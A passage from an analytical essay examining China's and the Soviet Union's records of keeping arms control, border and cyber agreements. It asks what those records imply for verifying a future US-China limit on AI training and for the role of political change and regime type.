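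The idea returned in 2026. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* quotes a source who said the Chinese were the first to raise reciprocal visits, possibly to each country's nuclear laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed this.

### Limits on two borders

In 1997 China agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to cap forces within 100 kilometers of their common borders, exchange figures on those forces every year and inspect one another. None of the other parties is known to have accused China of a serious breach. This is the closest Chinese precedent for a limit on AI that is checked by inspection, but it was an easy agreement to keep, because China was settling its border disputes with these countries and had little reason to mass troops there.

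China's border agreements with India have failed badly. In 1993 and 1996 the two countries promised to keep troop levels low along their disputed frontier, but they never agreed where the line ran or how many troops each side could keep there, and they arranged no routine inspections. In 2020 China moved large forces forward. India called this a violation, while China blamed Indian construction and incursions. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in a fight in the Galwan Valley that June. The soldiers used clubs and stones, partly because the 1996 agreement forbids opening fire near the line, a rule clear enough for them to follow even then.

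### The 2015 cyber pledge

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. This agreement is the closest parallel to a pledge on AI, since it covered hidden activity on private networks by people whose ties to the government were often unclear. It left both countries free to spy for military and diplomatic purposes. The two governments set up regular ministerial meetings and a hotline for complaints, but no inspections.

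The best public data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Between February 2013 and May 2016 it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of active break-ins per month fell from about 60 at the start to fewer than ten at the end. FireEye apparently counted each break-in in every month it lasted, because 262 in 40 months is only six or seven new ones a month. The fall could therefore reflect shorter break-ins as well as fewer.

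| Date | Event | What FireEye observed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, later part of FireEye, exposes a Chinese army hacking unit | About 60 active break-ins a month |
| May 2014 | Washington indicts five officers from the unit | A steady decline begins around mid-2014 |
| Summer 2015 | Washington prepares sanctions and Xi prepares to visit | The sharpest fall |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi make the pledge | The decline is already more than a year old |
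| Early 2016 | China reorganizes its military cyber forces | No more than about ten a month |

Chinese economic cyber-espionage in the US began to fall more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain the decline. It still looked like a success at the time. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall in two years and said security executives and government advisers thought that China "appears to be abiding" by the pledge. The timing of the decline fits well with the indictments that followed a 2013 report by the security company FireEye. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited embarrassment at the report and the indictments, according to NDTV.

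The sharp drop in summer 2015 is harder to interpret. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Fear of sanctions is another plausible cause, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the pledge because this fear was probably one reason Xi agreed to the pledge.

Xi was also tightening his control over the army. His anticorruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for themselves, which probably included officers who hacked companies on the side. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) lists this reform first among FireEye's explanations. Finally, some of the fall may not be real, because FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and China was shifting work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were better at avoiding detection.

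The break-ins also continued. In the nine months after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to take them. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, so an outsider would need to know who received the files to tell whether this broke the pledge. In another case, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor companies, but FireEye did not see them take data.

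Both governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside its terms. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, their group had since about 2014 been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. If so, part of the theft continued throughout the period when China seemed to be complying. Beijing denied the charges. They came during a trade war, which gave Washington a motive to publicize them, but the indictment was detailed and several American allies supported it.

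The pledge and the pressure around it probably reduced commercial hacking for a year or two without ending it. A similar pledge on AI would need a clearer boundary than "commercial advantage" and a way to discover violations that does not depend on victims noticing them. The word "knowingly" would again make violations hard to establish, because it is hard to prove what Beijing knew, as the dispute over distillation has shown.

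### Crisis calls and suspended talks

In January 1998 the two defense ministries signed a maritime agreement that committed them to regular meetings on safety at sea but did not require either side to answer the other's calls. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls.

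The two militaries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. It had already canceled several military talks, including meetings under the maritime agreement, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. Military contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

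China broke no explicit promise by refusing these calls, and the lack of such a promise is part of the problem. Chinese officers usually need political approval to speak to foreigners in a crisis, and their leaders may not yet know what happened. Beijing also treats contact as something Washington has to earn. Some Chinese officials fear that a reliable hotline would make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. In 2023 the defense minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

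That last objection hardly applies to an AI accident, which need not involve an American patrol, but the other two do. A channel for AI incidents would be more reliable if technicians on both sides could exchange basic facts without waiting for their leaders, and if the agreement set a deadline for answering. China can follow a routine of this kind. In September 2024 it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, even though relations were poor.

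Nuclear talks have been just as fragile. The two countries held one meeting on arms control in November 2023. China suspended further talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, four months before Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. As late as April 2026, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said the country had "no interest" in talks on strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

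Officials nevertheless met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings during 2026. On November 19, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits. However, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission could suggest flexibility, but CNN had reported six weeks earlier that China remained "adamant" against discussing limits on its buildup.

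### Hong Kong and the South China Sea

Critics can point to clearer breaches outside arms control. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy and its existing freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020 and rewrote its election rules in 2021. Britain then declared China in continuing breach of the treaty. China replies that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that the treaty gives Britain no right to supervise the city.

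On the day of the cyber pledge, Xi also said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Satellite images showed air defenses on them by the end of 2016, and in 2018 American officials said China had installed missiles. China calls the weapons defensive. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had violated the Philippines' rights under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified. China refused to take part in the case and rejected the ruling.

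Neither Britain nor the Philippines had much to withhold if China broke its promises. The cyber pledge of the same day was reciprocal and backed by a threat of sanctions, and China complied better with it, at least for a while. Beijing would have more reason to keep an AI limit than it had to keep its promises on Hong Kong and the islands, because the United States could resume training larger models as soon as it detected a breach. However, Hong Kong and the islands show that China will drop a commitment when it thinks territory or the party's control is at stake. It would probably drop an AI limit too if its leaders came to believe that the party's survival depended on a forbidden system.

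### Why China joined these agreements

China's reasons for signing arms control agreements in the 1990s offer some guide to when it might keep one on AI. The nuclear test ban is especially hard to explain by military interest, since China had carried out 45 tests against more than 1,000 by the United States, and signing made it harder for China to improve its warheads. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that Beijing signed because it cared about its standing and did not want other countries to blame it for blocking a popular treaty. He also found that the diplomats and scientists whom China trained for arms control negotiations began to argue for restraint at home.

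Evan Medeiros, who later advised Obama on China, gives more weight to American pressure in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a study of China's nuclear and missile exports. Washington combined sanctions with offers of technology and better relations, and China's promises gradually became more specific. Progress slowed when relations worsened, especially over Taiwan. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because Johnston explains why China signed a treaty that most of the world supported, and Medeiros explains why it gave up particular sales. But both study a much weaker China, which needed American goodwill and technology more than it does now.

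Chinese strategists have long suspected that arms control protects whoever is ahead. In 1963 Beijing denounced the first test ban as a fraud by the nuclear powers. Many Chinese experts also think openness favors the stronger side, because a small arsenal is safer if the enemy does not know where it is. They can also cite American withdrawals from treaties as a reason for caution. McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis.

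This suspicion makes China reluctant to sign agreements, but it is not evidence that China breaks the ones it signs. A government that planned to ignore limits on its warheads could have agreed to them decades ago and been praised for it.

### Which promises China has kept

| Promise | Clear limit? | Foreign inspectors in China? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces near the Russian and Central Asian borders | Yes | Yes | No known charge of serious breach |
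| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Yes | Regular inspections; American concerns about some research |
| Nuclear testing | Yes | No, because the treaty is not in force | No known large test since 1996; one small test alleged |
| Nuclear exports | Mostly | No, they visit the buyer | Better since 1996 |
| Missile exports | Only from 1994 | No | Early breaches; sales of parts continue |
| Commercial hacking | No | No | A fall, then an American charge of violation |
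| Biological weapons | No | No | Probable early breach; continuing suspicion |
| Indian border | No | No | India alleges serious breaches |
| Hong Kong's autonomy | Partly | No | Broken, according to Britain |
| South China Sea islands | No | No, but satellites can see them | Broken |

China has kept its security agreements best where the limit was clear and outsiders could check it. But inspections may not be the reason, because China may simply admit inspectors where it has little to hide. It had no great need for chemical weapons or for more troops on the Kazakh border, so it gave up far less under those agreements than it would under a cap on AI training.

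Penalties also seem to help. China improved its export controls under threat of sanctions and reduced its hacking after indictments. Satellite monitoring did not keep weapons off the islands, because nobody imposed a serious penalty when the weapons appeared. Agreements that depend on good relations have done worst in crises. Tension over Taiwan, for example, has interrupted talks and military contacts several times.

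The test ban is the best evidence of whether China keeps a promise that puts it at a disadvantage. For 30 years China has apparently carried out no explosion large enough for the global network to identify, although more testing would have helped it catch up with the United States. The only specific test that Washington has alleged was far too small for the network to identify. Either China has kept its word completely, or it has avoided only the violations that foreigners could detect. A cautious negotiator would assume the second and ask how small a violation of an AI limit inspectors could find.

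## Whether past nuclear agreements depended on political change

China has never accepted a limit on its own nuclear forces, so its record cannot show what would persuade a communist government to do so. The Soviet Union accepted several between 1963 and 1991, almost all while the Communist Party had a monopoly on power. Most of these agreements worked fairly well, which suggests that a one-party state can keep a serious arms agreement. The worst failure was a treaty that nobody could check. But the Soviet Union let inspectors into its military bases only after a new leader took over, which gives some support to the milder claim that some political change must come first.

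### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop further deliveries and prepared to attack the island. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

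Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, so the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check the withdrawal without inspectors entering Cuba or the Soviet Union. Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their departing ships so that American ships and aircraft could count them.

During the Cuban missile crisis, an urgent message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take up to 12 hours to arrive. On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward". Leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two governments agreed to upgrade it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, even though relations in 1984 were about as bad as they had been in 20 years.

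McGuire argues that the Cuban missile crisis made Soviet and American leaders feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe, and that their nuclear talks had produced "zero substantive results" before it. The second claim is a little too strong, because in 1959 both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets members inspect each other's bases there. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that they also came close to a partial test ban in spring 1960, before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. After the missile crisis, Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. The American envoy, W. Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev finally wanted one partly to isolate China.

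China had a serious nuclear scare in 1969, which McGuire overlooks in claiming that it never had a comparable crisis. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border that March. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing, the operator refused to connect him. By October most of China's leaders had left the capital for fear of a nuclear attack. The two governments held border talks but did not limit their weapons, so a frightening crisis does not always lead to arms control.

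The Cuban missile crisis made agreement more urgent but did not change the Soviet political system. Khrushchev, who had sent the missiles, later approved the hotline with Washington and the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### Why the full test ban failed

Public fear of radioactive fallout had been building since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. They stopped testing while they talked, but the pause had no treaty or inspections behind it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and together they tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962.

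Nuclear tests in the air leave debris that drifts across borders, but an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors to find out what caused them.

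The two sides could not agree on the number of visits. The figures below come mainly from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. The April figure is from a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year offered by Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
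| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wanted some | None |

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy said that nobody had made it.

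The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Washington based its figure of 20 on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have had a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven a 53 percent chance, and 20 a 90 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Part of the American demand was also based on a mistake, because Washington overestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

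Khrushchev had another reason to refuse. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also suspected they would be spies. Burr and Montford found that American officials hoped inspections would open Soviet society to "qualified observers", as President Dwight Eisenhower put it in 1959. Moscow noticed that Washington was asking for a small political change along with a test ban.

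Soviet secrecy was one obstacle to a full test ban, but there was also American opposition. Military chiefs wanted to keep testing, and conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could cheat. Unable to agree on a full ban, the American, British and Soviet governments negotiated a narrower treaty in about ten days in July 1963. It banned tests in the air, underwater and in space, all of which outsiders could detect. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

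This allowed the superpowers to avoid the question of inspectors, but they continued developing weapons through underground tests. Each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### Counting missiles from space

By 1972 satellites could do some of the work of inspectors. That May, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. Limiting defenses made both sides safer because a country with a strong nationwide missile defense might think it could attack first and survive.

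Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each side would verify compliance by its own "national technical means". These included spy satellites, which the two governments barely acknowledged having. Neither side could interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide anything from them.

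American officials were confident because satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the Nixon administration tried to save money in 1969 by canceling HEXAGON, a satellite that would photograph large areas in detail. It reversed the decision after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) pointed out that the American negotiating proposals relied on having the satellite.

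Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Washington had proposed a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads, checked by on-site inspections, but wanted to remain free to build them. A former American delegate told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that this made the offer plainly unacceptable to Moscow, since the United States had already tested such a missile. Both countries went on to deploy multiple warheads, and their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. The lack of inspectors was part of the problem, but Washington also wanted to preserve its lead, which it expected to last but soon lost.

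The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty within about seven years. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could guide a national missile defense. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, several years after construction began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

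Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note, later published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze did not admit this publicly until October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, but Katayev's note suggests that some officials had known the truth for almost three years.

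Shevardnadze presented the affair as an argument for openness, and the new political climate probably made it easier for him to admit the violation. But the United States had also refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar. The satellite had detected the violation before the radar was working, without help from Soviet journalists or legislators.

### Inspectors under Gorbachev

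Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Eighteen months later, in Stockholm, his government and 34 others agreed to announce large military exercises at least 42 days in advance and to accept inspections they had no right to refuse. Moscow had never before accepted automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep in its own territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, so Lundin considers the agreement more important for its principle than for its protection against a surprise attack. Lundin adds that militaries elsewhere had resisted inspections too.

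The inspections started when Soviet society had barely begun to open, well before the main political reforms. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov remained in internal exile until December 1986. Contested national elections came in 1989, and the Communist Party lost its legal monopoly on power in 1990.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers (State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001).

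| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| Declared sites at home | 31 | 133 |
| Inspections carried out, 1988–2001 | 851 | 540 |

Inspectors first visited every declared site to check the numbers, and later watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. Each side had up to 30 inspectors at a time monitoring a missile factory in the other country around the clock. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could x-ray the containers as they left.

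The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It also accepted such extensive inspections that the United States scaled back its own demands, because American intelligence agencies and defense companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have unrestricted access.

### Why the Soviet Union agreed

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the change in Moscow's position to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the armed forces and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Hotta does not consider the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 decisive. On this account, the shift required a change of leadership, but not free elections or an independent press.

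Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) put more weight on economic decline. The Soviet economy was stagnating and the military consumed perhaps 15 percent or more of it, so Gorbachev had good reason to want to spend less on the rivalry. Yet his predecessors faced much the same economy and did not admit inspectors. Economic strain therefore better explains why a Soviet leader might want an agreement than why one was reached in 1987.

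American pressure alone does not explain the timing of the agreement either. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983. They accepted similar terms in 1987. The deployment gave Reagan something to trade, but a deal also required a Soviet leadership that wanted one.

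*Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) instead stresses that Reagan reassured Gorbachev by showing goodwill and a desire to negotiate, often against the advice of his own officials. If that is right, agreements encouraged political change as well as following from it. In *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri (2024) similarly thinks any convincing account must include both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them.

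Some statistical evidence also suggests that leadership changes help. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), which uses data on agreements from 1816 to 2007, found that arms control between adversaries becomes more likely when a country has domestic upheaval, including a change of leader or public unrest. A rival sees a chance that the country's policy will change but cannot be sure, so it asks for intrusive checks. The data do not show that upheaval is necessary, and unrest can make agreements more likely even when the government does not become more democratic.

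The most plausible reading is that economic strain and NATO's missiles gave Moscow reasons to bargain, and a new leader was willing to act on them. That would support waiting for Xi's successor more than waiting for the end of party rule, but Washington did not wait for Gorbachev. In January 1985, while the ailing hard-liner Konstantin Chernenko still led the Soviet Union, the two governments agreed to resume nuclear talks. The talks opened on March 12, the day after the party chose Gorbachev. Because the talks were already arranged, negotiators could make use of the change in leadership even though nobody could have planned its timing.

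China today is also much stronger economically than the Soviet Union was in 1985, so a new Chinese leader might need a bargain less than Gorbachev did.

### What the Soviet Union and Russia hid

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence against relying on either a signed treaty or a political opening. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. The treaty has no inspectors. Soon after signing, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, as cover for much of a secret program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

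In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The biological weapons program continued under Gorbachev, even while the Soviet press exposed other official lies and American inspectors were stationed at the Votkinsk missile plant. Western governments understood the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. They raised the matter privately, partly to avoid endangering their other dealings with Gorbachev.

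Russia's first elected president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to stop. American and British experts visited several civilian laboratories, but Russia never opened its main military ones, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The end of communist rule led Russia to admit the program existed, but not to grant full access. Stronger inspection rights might have exposed the program earlier, though a vaccine plant can look much like one that makes weapons.

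Post-communist Russia also broke the INF Treaty, whose main promise the Soviet Communist Party had kept. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. In July 2014 the United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

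A supporter of political change could answer that Russia's democracy had failed by then. That is a fair point, but it means China would have to become a democracy and remain one for decades.

During many of the same years, Russia largely complied with New START, a treaty signed in 2010 that limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. American officials repeatedly judged that Russia was within the treaty's main limits while also accusing it of building the missile that the INF Treaty banned. The difference may be due to inspections, which only New START still had. But Russia also wanted the banned missile more than extra long-range weapons. Russia refused to resume New START inspections after the pandemic and suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

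### Argentina and Brazil, South Africa, and Iran

In Argentina and Brazil, political change came before the binding agreement. Both had secret uranium enrichment programs under military rule. Argentina returned to elected government in 1983 and Brazil to civilian government in 1985, and their presidents soon began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect their nuclear material. This is the precedent that most strongly supports the view that cooperation requires political change first, though the military governments had already begun to improve relations with a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The two countries were also much less hostile to each other than the United States and China are.

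South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons shortly before its political system changed. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the country's six nuclear bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in July 1991, and international inspectors later checked its account of what it had built. It held its first election open to all races in 1994. De Klerk was already preparing for the end of white minority rule, and some historians think he did not want to leave the bombs to a Black-led government. Fighting in Angola had also wound down, so the weapons had lost much of their purpose.

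Iran's nuclear agreement of 2015 involved even less political change. Secret talks with American officials began in Oman in 2012, when the hard-liner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was president. Hassan Rouhani, a more moderate president elected in 2013, completed the deal, but Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had the final say throughout. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until a change of American president led the United States to withdraw in 2018. Libya also gave up its nuclear program in 2003 without a change of ruler.

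### Political conditions and results

| Agreement | Means of checking | Political conditions in the state under suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None needed | No change | Lasted through later crises |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | From outside | No change | Largely kept |
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | Satellites and other national technical means | No change | One serious Soviet breach, later corrected |
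| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | No change at signing; the breach survived the opening | Very large Soviet breach |
| Stockholm agreement, 1986 | On-site visits | New leader, with the opening just beginning | Inspections went ahead |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Resident inspectors and short-notice visits | New leader and partial opening under party rule | Missiles destroyed; Russian breach after inspections ended |
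| New START, 2010 | Short-notice visits and satellites | Authoritarian rule, with no opening | Main limits kept for years; Russia suspended it in 2023 |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Joint and international inspectors | Military rule had already ended | Kept |
| South Africa's disarmament, 1991 | International inspectors | New leader; majority rule came later | Kept |
| Iran's agreement, 2015 | International inspectors | New president under the same supreme leader | Kept until the United States left |

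Agreements that outsiders could check from a distance needed no political change. Most agreements with inspectors followed a change of leader, but only the one between Argentina and Brazil followed a change of regime. Ten cases are too few to establish whether nuclear agreements depend on political change, particularly since governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep.

### How AI differs from missiles and tests

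Limits on finished AI models would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. Satellites can count missile silos, which stay in place, and inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles, but they could not prove that China or the United States had deleted every copy of a model. Limits on training would have more in common with the missile treaties than limits on finished models would, because data centers are easier to find than files.

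Missiles also have no civilian use. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. An inspector looking for a weapon would see many commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. This could help with a limit on autonomous weapons, but it would do little about a civilian system that escaped human control.

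Aschenbrenner's warning that a little cheating could matter more with AI than with large nuclear arsenals also applies here, since nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. James Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, a cheater would gain less than the most alarming forecasts suggest. But Karl Mueller, also in that collection, points out that governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might strike first.

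Time is another difference. The test ban talks took almost five years, and the INF inspections continued for 13. If the capability of AI models doubles every four months, as McGuire estimates, it would double 15 times in five years. Negotiators would need rules they could revise much faster than the nuclear powers revised theirs.

The nuclear powers also agreed on what a nuclear explosion does. The US and Chinese governments disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and an accident might not persuade them both. They might also spend weeks arguing about who or what was responsible for an AI attack, whereas everybody knew after the missile crisis whose missiles had been in Cuba.

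These differences make openness more important for verifying limits on AI than it was for verifying limits on missile silos. Americans could count Soviet launchers despite Soviet secrecy, but that secrecy hid a vast biological weapons program for years. The more a forbidden AI project resembles a laboratory, the more an agreement will depend on inspectors' rights inside the country and on people there who are willing to talk.

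## Whether democracies and autocracies differ in keeping agreements

Ten nuclear agreements are too few to show whether dictatorships break their word more often than democracies. Political scientists have tested the question on much larger sets of threats, alliances and treaties. Democracies do modestly better in some tests and no better in others, and dictatorships differ from one another about as much as they differ from democracies. China is hard to place in this research because it has moved from collective party leadership toward rule by one man.

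### Who can punish a leader

Much of the research starts from a theory about threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) treats a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down faces "audience costs", or punishment at home, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing are less likely to bluff, so their threats are easier to believe. Other researchers have applied the idea to promises. If voters punish a president for breaking an agreement, foreign governments have more reason to expect the president to keep it.

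Voters can punish a leader at elections, and the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials can do the same in many dictatorships. In her account, the officials must be able to remove the leader and must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk. The Soviet elite removed Khrushchev in 1964 with the help of the KGB, which he did not control. Members of Argentina's military junta ousted three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

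Weeks tested this on about 1,600 armed disputes from 1946 to 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, on the theory that targets resist less when they believe the threat. The estimates below control for differences in power, geography, alliances and the subject of the dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance of a military response |
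|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| One-party government | 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | 27% |
| Military government | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

One-party governments did as well as stable democracies. Democracies less than three years old did almost as badly as personal dictatorships, probably because foreigners could not yet tell whether the new rules would hold.

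Later work has weakened the case that democracies have an advantage at all in making credible threats. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) pointed out that most disputes in the standard data, which Weeks also used, contain no explicit demand backed by a threat. In cases that did, they found that democracies were no more successful than other governments. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) found that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war. Democracies can therefore choose more carefully which crises to enter, so their threats may look more credible than they are.

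Researchers also disagree about whether audiences punish leaders for backing down, a penalty known as audience costs. In a 2011 study of individual crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether the leader had been consistent. They also found that authoritarian governments facing a democratic threat did not reason about audience costs as the theory predicts. If the same holds for promises, American voters' ability to punish a president for breaking a commitment will not make Beijing trust that commitment more. Many tests are also partly circular because they use regime type as a stand-in for audience costs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to avoid this by estimating the costs directly, from a model in which countries consider future disputes as well as the present one.

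### Xi and the party elite

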